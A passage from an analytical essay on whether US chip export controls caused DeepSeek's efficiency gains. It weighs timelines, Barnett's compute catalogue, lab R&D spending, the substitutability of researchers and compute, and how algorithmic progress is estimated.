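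The order of events in the table is more informative, because it shows that the methods that made DeepSeek famous date from a fairly mild shortage. DeepSeek's founder has said that latent attention took a team months to get working, so the project probably began in late 2023 or early 2024. Until October 2023 the lab could legally buy H800s, which performed nearly as well as H100s, and its parent already owned 10,000 A100s. Even in 2024, China imported about a million chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). RAND notes that if Washington had banned the H800 from the start, DeepSeek might have had to train V3 on H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100.

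A mild shortage can still encourage innovation if people expect it to get worse, as British inventors did during the cotton famine. DeepSeek's managers may have expected in October 2022 that the rules would tighten. But nobody has published evidence that such an expectation led to any of these methods.

Two of the other dates also make it less likely that the innovations were simply responses to the rules. The memory-chip limits of December 2024 came only weeks before V3, far too late to influence it. DeepSeek published its first version of sparse attention two months before Washington restricted the H20, although the technique would make sense as a response because it reduces the work of serving users, the chip's main use.

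Efficiency also kept improving after DeepSeek apparently got better hardware. There are signs that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips for V4, yet V4 and V4.1-Flash have far smaller caches than V3. If only the quality of its training chips had mattered, the pressure to economise should have eased. But DeepSeek was still short of chips for serving users, which is where these methods save the most.

### Methods designed for weak chips

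A method that is only worth using on restricted hardware would be strong evidence that the restriction caused it. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite DeepSeek as having countered restrictions with innovation, because its software made up for the H800's limited bandwidth. CSIS makes the same connection.

The connection between scarcity and these innovations is weaker than it looks. Nvidia slowed only the links between chips in the same machine. The worst delays in training V3 came from the links between machines, which are commonly no faster in H100 clusters, and DualPipe mainly hides the traffic on those links. A lab training the same model on H100s would have faced much the same problem and wanted a similar solution. The rule that limits each token to four machines depends on links within a machine being faster than links between machines, and that difference is larger on the H100.

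DeepSeek's work on 8-bit numbers wasn't a response to a restriction either. Its engineers had to correct imprecise addition that affects Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the H100.

DeepSeek did adapt one part of V3's training to the H800's slowed links between chips. Engineers often split the arithmetic of a single layer among the chips in a machine, which requires very fast links. DeepSeek saved enough memory in other ways to avoid this split in training. This is a reasonable example of induced innovation, though it prevented a loss on the H800 and would gain little on an H100.

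Mixture of experts, the method that saved the most compute, was an unlikely response to the restriction. It accounts for nearly all of V3's advantage over Llama in training compute, but it greatly increases communication between chips. A lab whose only problem was slow links between chips would have had good reason to avoid it.

A lab whose problem is too few chips, rather than slow links between them, would want any method that saves compute, so general methods such as latent attention and mixture of experts could still be responses to scarcity. But every lab wants these methods to cut costs, so their design can't show why DeepSeek developed them.

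### Efficiency at labs with plenty of chips

Google, which designs its own AI chips, did much of the early work on mixture of experts. Noam Shazeer and colleagues there used thousands of experts in a language model in 2017, and Google extended the idea to much larger systems with GShard in 2020. DeepSeek improved the design with smaller experts and its method of balancing the work among them, but a company with ample computing power had already pursued that design for years.

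American labs also put effort into small, cheap models. Lin and Heim mention Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's small version of GPT-4 as products of labs that constantly optimise within a fixed budget. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That was before DeepSeek released V3, although its V2 may have contributed to the fall by starting a price war in China.

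Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compare developers directly. They collected the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log c + δ + ν + ε

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and c is its training compute. The term δ captures progress shared by all models released in the same period, ν captures the advantage of a particular developer, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model. Ten times as much compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79. A developer whose models score 0.79 higher than their compute and release date predict therefore gets credit for using compute ten times as efficiently.

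By this measure, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, while Microsoft, which has never been subject to the controls, used it 60.5 times as efficiently. As a group, the best-known Chinese and American developers cut the compute needed for a fixed, fairly low score by a factor of 50 over the period.

I would not conclude from the figures that Microsoft's engineers are 26 times better than DeepSeek's.

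The method counts good training data and learning from a stronger model as efficiency, and Microsoft is known for small models trained on carefully prepared data. Models from the same developer also differ widely, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Still, DeepSeek doesn't stand out in this comparison, as it should if shortage were the main source of efficiency.

Secrecy probably makes American labs look less inventive than they are. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail, while the leading American companies often don't. According to CSIS, American firms had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them secret, though other techniques were new.

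### What Liang Wenfeng has said

Both sides quote Liang's remark, in a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The remark is good evidence that DeepSeek would have bought more chips if it could, and so was constrained. But it doesn't show what his engineers would have done with more chips. They might have invented the same methods and used them to train a larger model.

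In the same interview, Liang says latent attention began when a young researcher, reviewing how attention mechanisms had developed, thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team to make it work. Liang doesn't mention chips in this account. Elsewhere he says that other Chinese companies could reasonably copy the design of Meta's Llama to make products quickly, but that DeepSeek was aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, and so had to get "stronger model capability with limited resources". This suggests that scarcity played some role, alongside ambition.

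Another of Liang's statements is harder to reconcile with the view that scarcity had made Chinese labs unusually efficient. He estimated that China's best labs needed twice as much compute as the best labs abroad because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and that their less efficient use of data doubled the requirement again. CSIS cites his figure of two to four times as a penalty for using restricted chips, but in this interview he attributes the gap to model design, training and data. If he was right, China's best labs were still about four times less efficient than the leaders after almost two years of controls.

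Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that, according to leaked minutes, Liang told investors in July 2026 that all the differences between China and the United States in talent, models and applications come down to computing power. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. If the minutes are accurate, Liang thinks the shortage has hurt DeepSeek overall, though it may still have prompted some innovation. He was also asking for money at the time, some of it for chips.

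### Other explanations

DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was optimising computers long before the controls. It had worked in high-frequency trading, where firms rewrite their systems to react to news billionths of a second sooner than their competitors. By mid-2022 it had spent about $180 million on two data centres. CSIS reports that American AI labs also recruit engineers from this industry. Experience in trading could explain why DeepSeek was able to write its own communication software for V3. It explains latent attention less well, because that was an idea about model design, and trading firms mainly care about speed.

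A small budget would also make a lab economise, whatever the rules on chips. Liang's remark about money counts against this explanation for the early models, as does the estimate that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers. The explanation is more plausible for later models, because DeepSeek was reportedly short of cash in 2025 and completed its first outside funding round only in May 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion).

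Price competition in China is another likely cause of the later methods. V2 cost users 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the price of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their own prices. This price war can't have caused latent attention, which helped make V2 cheap enough to start the war. But from then on, every Chinese lab had a strong commercial reason to reduce the cost of serving users, and V3.2, V4 and V4.1-Flash all reduced it.

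DeepSeek's hiring and management may matter most. Liang said the V2 team consisted mainly of recent graduates and doctoral students, none of whom had returned from overseas. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports from the 2026 minutes that researchers spend about half their time on projects they choose themselves, as long as compute is available. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek concentrated on research for two years while larger Chinese firms released chatbots and ran marketing campaigns.

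The same export rules applied to those larger firms, but in mid-2024 most Chinese companies were still copying Llama's architecture, according to Liang's interviewer. Tencent released a large mixture-of-experts model that November, trained on H20s, but DeepSeek had already published its own design by then. So the shortage was not enough on its own to make a lab innovate. It may still have influenced what a capable and unusually independent team chose to work on.

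### Attempts at a proper test

The best available test would compare how fast efficiency improved before and after a rule change, at labs the rule affected and labs it didn't. Suppose the affected labs went from doubling their efficiency each year to quadrupling it, while the other labs went from tripling it to quadrupling it. The annual gain would have risen by a factor of 2 at the affected labs and 1.33 at the others. The estimated effect of the rule would be the ratio of the two, a factor of 1.5 a year.

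Jin and colleagues come closest to this, using research papers instead of models. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to saving compute, such as compression, efficient inference and running models on phones. They tracked the difference between Chinese and American output on each topic, relative to the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. China's relative output rose in several of these areas. They say this is consistent with an effect of the controls but do not claim to have proved one.

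The result is weaker than it sounds, because the study counts contributions without adjusting for the growth of AI research as a whole. Suppose China and the United States each start with 100 contributions on efficiency per quarter, and total AI research output then doubles in China and grows by half in the United States. China would then lead by 50 even if neither country had changed its priorities. China's AI research did grow much faster over this period. The study also counts each author of a paper separately, so larger teams raise the figures.

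Its data include only three quarters before the controls, too few to show whether China was already moving towards efficiency. ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule and gave researchers everywhere a new reason to make language models cheaper. And many of the Chinese researchers may not have been short of chips. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) finds that 30.4 percent of language-processing papers involving China report computing hardware in the top fifth for their year, the highest share of any country.

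*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports that AI benchmark performance improved after successive restrictions on Nvidia chips. Performance was improving almost everywhere, so this can't show that the restrictions caused the improvement. The paper proposes further tests of how labs adapt.

No published study appears to have made the full comparison using the efficiency of actual models. Data from Mertens and colleagues could support part of it. Their sample begins in the month of the first controls, so it has no earlier period to compare with, but it covers a year before the October 2023 rule and well over a year after it. Their analysis gives each developer a single efficiency advantage for the whole period. Letting that advantage change after October 2023 would show whether Chinese developers improved faster than American ones after losing access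 to the H800.

Even then, the answer could be wrong in either direction. American labs adopt methods that DeepSeek publishes, which would hide some of the effect of scarcity. Chinese labs that train on the outputs of American models would look more efficient than they are, which would exaggerate it.

A comparison within China would avoid some of these problems. Some Chinese labs, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, have released models with traces of Blackwell chips, while the newest models examined from others, including Alibaba and Tencent, show traces only of Hopper chips. All these companies face the same price war and can read the same papers. If scarcity drives efficiency, the companies without Blackwells should have improved their efficiency faster than the others after the others obtained the chips. But the labs that got Blackwells may also have had more money or better engineers, so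 a researcher would need to know how quickly each lab was improving before then.

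## Can a lab discover better algorithms without much compute?

A shortage of chips gives a lab a reason to look for more efficient methods, but it also leaves the lab with less compute for the experiments needed to find them. To learn whether a new kind of attention or a new optimiser will improve a large language model, researchers have to train one model with the change and one without it, compare the results, and often repeat the test at a larger size. These tests use compute even when the idea fails, as many do.

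Suppose a lab has 10²⁵ FLOP a year for research, and testing one idea takes 2 × 10²² FLOP (both figures are invented). It can then test 500 ideas, and if one in 50 works, it finds ten improvements a year. If the lab loses nine tenths of its research compute, it can test 50 ideas and should expect to find one improvement. It could do better by choosing its ideas more carefully or by learning as much from smaller tests. Researchers' disagreement is mostly about how much these methods can help.

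### What 36 methods took to develop

The main evidence that small experiments can produce good methods is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. It lists 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train all the models trained for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need many chips for only a short time. The table gives a few examples, with speeds converted to the equivalent number of H100s.

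| Method | Year | FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the standard design | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| AdamW, the usual optimiser | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing stored data among chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P, which splits training among thousands of chips | 2021 | Negligible | 479 |
| FlashAttention, faster software for attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
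| DeepSeek's small experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Barnett then asked how many of these methods people could still have developed under a limit on compute. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would have allowed about half of them. So would a limit of eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server.

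Nine of the methods, a quarter of the total, took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers don't need to train a model to check that its quality stays the same. But researchers still have to check that the method is faster on a large system, and five of the nine took hardware equivalent to 16 to 479 H100s.

The compute needed to develop new algorithms is growing quickly. Among methods that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used rose 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used rose 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Chips' performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical method will take 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a third of V3's final training run, and about 1,000 H100s.

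Barnett concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically by themselves. He also infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already. He would still keep the controls, but he would add other measures, such as legal frameworks, because he worries that efficient algorithms will let people build dangerous AI with little hardware.

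His inference is plausible for any single method. Running at the speed they reached when training V3, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could have done all the published experiments on latent attention in less than three days. Eight of the same chips would have taken almost two years. DeepSeek's access to computing power was far closer to the first case than the second.

But the finding that half the methods took little compute is weak evidence about recent research. All eight methods from 2024 are in the half of the catalogue that took more compute. DeepSeek developed five of them, and three of those (small experts, latent attention and its version of predicting several tokens at once) are among the five that took the most compute of the 36. Together, the published experiments for DeepSeek's five methods took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 16 percent of V3's final run. The result for eight H100s is even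 weaker evidence, because Barnett could estimate the hardware for only 23 methods, and those 23 exclude eight of the ten that took the most FLOP.

Developing the algorithms also took more compute than these figures show, as Barnett acknowledges. Papers rarely describe failed experiments, and he did not count the earlier research a method built on or later tests of it at larger scale. He left out closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run the largest experiments, and post-training, where reinforcement learning now takes much more compute than it used to.

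But the researchers in Barnett's catalogue had little reason to save compute. With less of it, they might have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner, or looked for different kinds of methods. Barnett does not model this, so although his figures are a lower limit on the compute people used, they may be higher than what was needed.

The catalogue also shows how much a constrained lab can borrow. Of the 17 methods Barnett lists for V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek.

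### How much labs spend on experiments

Company accounts give some idea of the costs that published papers leave out. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. The final training runs of the models it released took only about a tenth of that.

These figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. OpenAI had also spread its research costs over several years in its accounts. If it spread them over three years rather than the two assumed here, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be about 8 percent.

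*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same comparison for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
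| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's FLOP, using a range of rental prices and assumptions about how busy the chips were. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12 percent, though the spending total would still include the research behind them.

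The remaining money paid for experiments as well as for generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments also keep chips less busy than final runs do, so their share of the arithmetic is smaller than their share of the spending.

A lab that follows the leaders may need fewer experiments, since it can read their papers or train on their models' outputs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. Z.ai doesn't fit, because it spends nearly as small a share on final runs as OpenAI does. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, because a follower still has to find out what works and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run.

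If DeepSeek divided its compute spending in similar proportions, the $5.576 million for V3's final run would imply $25 million to $58 million of compute for research and development, though this is only a guess.

These proportions are hard to reconcile with Barnett's low figures. The published experiments for DeepSeek's five methods were equivalent to 16 percent of one final run. But everything other than the final runs cost 3.4 times as much as the final runs at MiniMax, and 9.4 times as much at OpenAI. Failed experiments and synthetic data probably explain much of the difference. Some of it may come from experiments that labs run because they have the chips, and could give up without losing much. The accounts can't show how large that part is, because they record what labs bought and not what the labs would have discovered with less compute.

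OpenAI has since moved further towards research. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would rise to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

### Can researchers replace compute?

How much a compute shortage slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 percent rise in researchers' pay relative to the price of compute leads a lab to use 2 percent more compute per researcher. If it is close to zero, the lab hardly changes that ratio, because its researchers need a certain amount of compute to do their work.

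Suppose researchers and compute have equal weight in producing research. Let L be the number of researchers and K the research compute, both set to 1 before the shortage. For an elasticity σ, research output is

R = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(KL). If σ = 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1. If compute then falls to a tenth and the number of researchers stays the same, R = 1/(½ × 10 + ½ × 1) = 1/5.5, or about 18 percent of its original value.

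The table gives the result for three elasticities. Its third column assumes that the lab's own discoveries would normally have tripled efficiency in a year, and that progress slows in proportion to research output.

| Elasticity | Research output | Efficiency gain in a year | Researchers needed to restore output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 1.6-fold | 2.8 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 1.4-fold | 10 times as many |
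| 0.5 | 18% | 1.2-fold | No number is enough |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would raise output only from 18 to 20 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the shortage would have to make research about three times as productive just to keep efficiency rising at its old rate, and more productive still to offset the missing chips. A lab that can copy methods from others would lose less.

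Giving compute and researchers equal weight may be too favourable to the constrained lab. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the same cut reduces research output to 30, 22 or 14 percent.

### An attempt to measure the elasticity

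*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1 in its main model before testing other values. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of four labs: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024, but three of the labs started after 2014, so the dataset has only 27 observations, each for one lab in one year.

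Their first version uses the equation

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the average wage and r the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and labs used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily. In the example with equal weights, this would leave a lab with 46 percent of its research output after a tenfold cut.

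The second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. It replaces research compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its best model. This number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. Although the price of a FLOP fell, training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The elasticity is estimated at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional experiments, and a tenfold cut in experiments would cut research output tenfold.

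If a constrained lab cuts both its experiments and its final training run to a tenth, it can run as many experiments near its own frontier as before, so in this version its research does not slow down. But its frontier now consists of much smaller models, and what it learns from them may not apply to the models its rivals are training.

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, which fell from 2.58 to about zero. The first version is also less stable than they suggest. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers its estimate to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 means that researchers and compute are complements, the opposite of their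 main finding.

The most serious problem is that they had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. You's estimate for the same company and year implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on final training runs. The error would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio were constant, but it would if the ratio changed over time. The assumption matters most for the second version, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level for every lab in every year. Their employee figures also include people who do no research.

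In a later paper, to which Whitfill and Wu contributed, Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. They propose that labs give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No lab appears to have published results from either method.

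### AI systems as researchers

An AI system that does research adds labour, but it runs on chips that the lab could use for experiments. This can be a bad trade for a lab whose main shortage is chips. In the example with equal weights, when a lab loses nine tenths of its compute, each remaining experiment becomes more valuable relative to additional labour. Moving a chip from experiments to AI researchers is then worthwhile only if the chip supplies 10^(1/σ) times as much labour as it would have needed to before the shortage. That is about 3 times as much if the elasticity σ is 2, 10 times if it is 1, and 100 times if it is 0.5.

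Economists have only begun to study this choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, models AI researchers that run on compute but leaves the compute for their experiments to future work.

AI researchers already use a noticeable amount of compute. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of research compute going to its internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), these systems worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the company's research organisation, and the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

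At $2 per chip per hour, $600 would rent about 12 chips for a day. A lab with 200 researchers who each used that much every day would need 2,500 chips, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. The real number would be lower because OpenAI's prices include a profit margin, but a lab short of chips would still notice the use.

AI researchers' experiments may take even more compute than running the AI researchers themselves. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading lab will spend 5 to 10 percent of its compute on running AI researchers and 35 percent on their experiments. These are projections, but OpenAI's experience is consistent with them. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, although the company's supply of compute had grown too. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important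 as other bottlenecks shrink.

OpenAI's researchers also seem to want to run more experiments than their chips allow. When the company restricted work on its powerful Astra model in August, the compute assigned to such models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved about 85 percent of the freed compute to other models.

The evidence that AI systems can also save compute is encouraging but thin. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google system that found ways to cut language model training time by 1 percent. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several improvements to the company's inference software, and that efficiency is essential in a "compute-constrained world". But OpenAI was promoting the model at the time, and outsiders can't tell how much its engineers would have saved without it.

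A test by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, suggests that such savings soon become harder to find. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each additional 1 percent of speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on inference and experiments. These results come from a single run, and the agents may do better on software that fewer people have already optimised. A lab with limited computing power could still benefit, since it can afford the cheap improvements.

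A chip shortage would matter much less if AI systems could keep accelerating their own improvement on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that an early 2026 model made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues treat that estimate as probably too high, but even if it is accurate, the gain since early 2025 is only about 9 percent per point. The gain per point has been rising as the systems improve, but it could fall again if experiments become the bottleneck, because the lab would have plenty of AI labour but too few chips to test its ideas without waiting.

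## Do efficiency gains found at small scale match those at large scale?

A lab short of chips tests its ideas on small models, and its final models are usually smaller than those of better-supplied rivals. These differences in size matter if some methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs. The lab would then gain less from those methods, and its small tests might not show that they work.

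### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) describes two ways to measure how fast methods improve. One is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before, and see how quickly the requirement falls. Only a handful of models qualify at each level, so this can produce absurd rates such as 30,000-fold a year. The other is to fit an equation that relates performance, compute and release date across many models, which makes the accuracy of the result depend on the equation.

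The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper that Ho led, which fitted such an equation to hundreds of models. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the 2024 paper found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of capability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. The estimated gain over the whole period is 22,000-fold. The equation assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower.

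Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different approach. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then used the equation

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the effect of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about 6 a year.

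The estimate of k is the weak point, because it requires models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. The researchers had only three such families, each a version of Meta's Llama with four models. One family implies a rate of fourfold a year and another implies twentyfold.

Ho's best guess in February 2026 was efficiency gains of tenfold a year, including improvements in post-training, though he said the guess could easily change. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from the same month, lists two lower figures. One is Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and the other is a threefold rate that researchers calculated from the falling prices of open models.

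| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper led by Ho | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | Not given here |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models at each date | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods at each date | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80 percent interval) |
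| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Not given here |

Several-fold progress a year is therefore plausible, but nobody can say with confidence whether it is threefold or tenfold. The equation above also has the same k for old and new methods, so it holds only if compute requirements fall equally fast for small and large models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true and say they lacked the data to test it.

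### Where did the factor of 22,000 come from?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular methods. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one in a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

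| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the model's numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula in the feed-forward layers | 1.17 |
| A simpler method of rescaling | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training updates | Less than 1.05 |

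The changes gave smaller gains in combination. The individual results implied that the changes made to the transformer since 2017 would make it 3.55 times as efficient, but together they made it only 1.33 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains also predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older design that transformers replaced, but it was 7.9 times as efficient. The measured gains depend somewhat on the method of calculation. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7 rather than 1.33, and 5.9 rather than 7.9.

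Some improvements are hard to test on such small models, so the researchers took estimates from earlier studies: a factor of about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these together and by 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### The transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes to see whether the gap between them stayed the same. For both designs, prediction error falls towards a floor of about 1.9 as compute rises. The distance from that floor shrinks as a power of compute:

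error − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute and A is a constant. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improves faster as compute grows.

The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. To bring the error within a distance e of the floor, a model needs compute proportional to e^(−1/a). The exponent −1/a is about −10.8 for the transformer and −14.9 for the LSTM, so the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's scales as e^(−4.2). At a distance of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a distance of 2.5, the ratio should be larger by a factor of (3.4/2.5)^4.2, or about 3.6, which gives roughly 29 and matches the reported figure.

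By contrast, a transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. The later improvements to it therefore save nearly the same share of compute at every size the researchers tested.

Another large gain came from a better balance between model size and training data. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times as large and uses 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and training data should grow about equally. This is the Chinchilla rule, named after the model they trained with it. The formula in Gundlach and colleagues implies that switching to it cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 29 at the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP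 of DeepSeek-V3.

The Kaplan rule shows how small experiments can mislead. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had used. A lab that never trains large models would lose little by following the rule, and would be unlikely to discover that it was wrong.

Extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains are:

| Source of improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
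|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From the Kaplan to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and later components | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The logarithmic scale is appropriate because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the reconstructed total, but that total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenisation or errors in either estimate could explain the difference.

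The researchers estimate that algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP might have been only 20-fold over the same period, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years. If they are right, a lab that could train only very small models would have gained much less from a decade of published research than the largest labs did.

The measured annual rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a lab trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer each year and invents nothing new. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but its efficiency relative to ordinary transformers doesn't rise at all. Part of the trend of threefold progress a year may likewise come from the growth of compute, so a lab whose supply of chips stops growing can't count on that trend.

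### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

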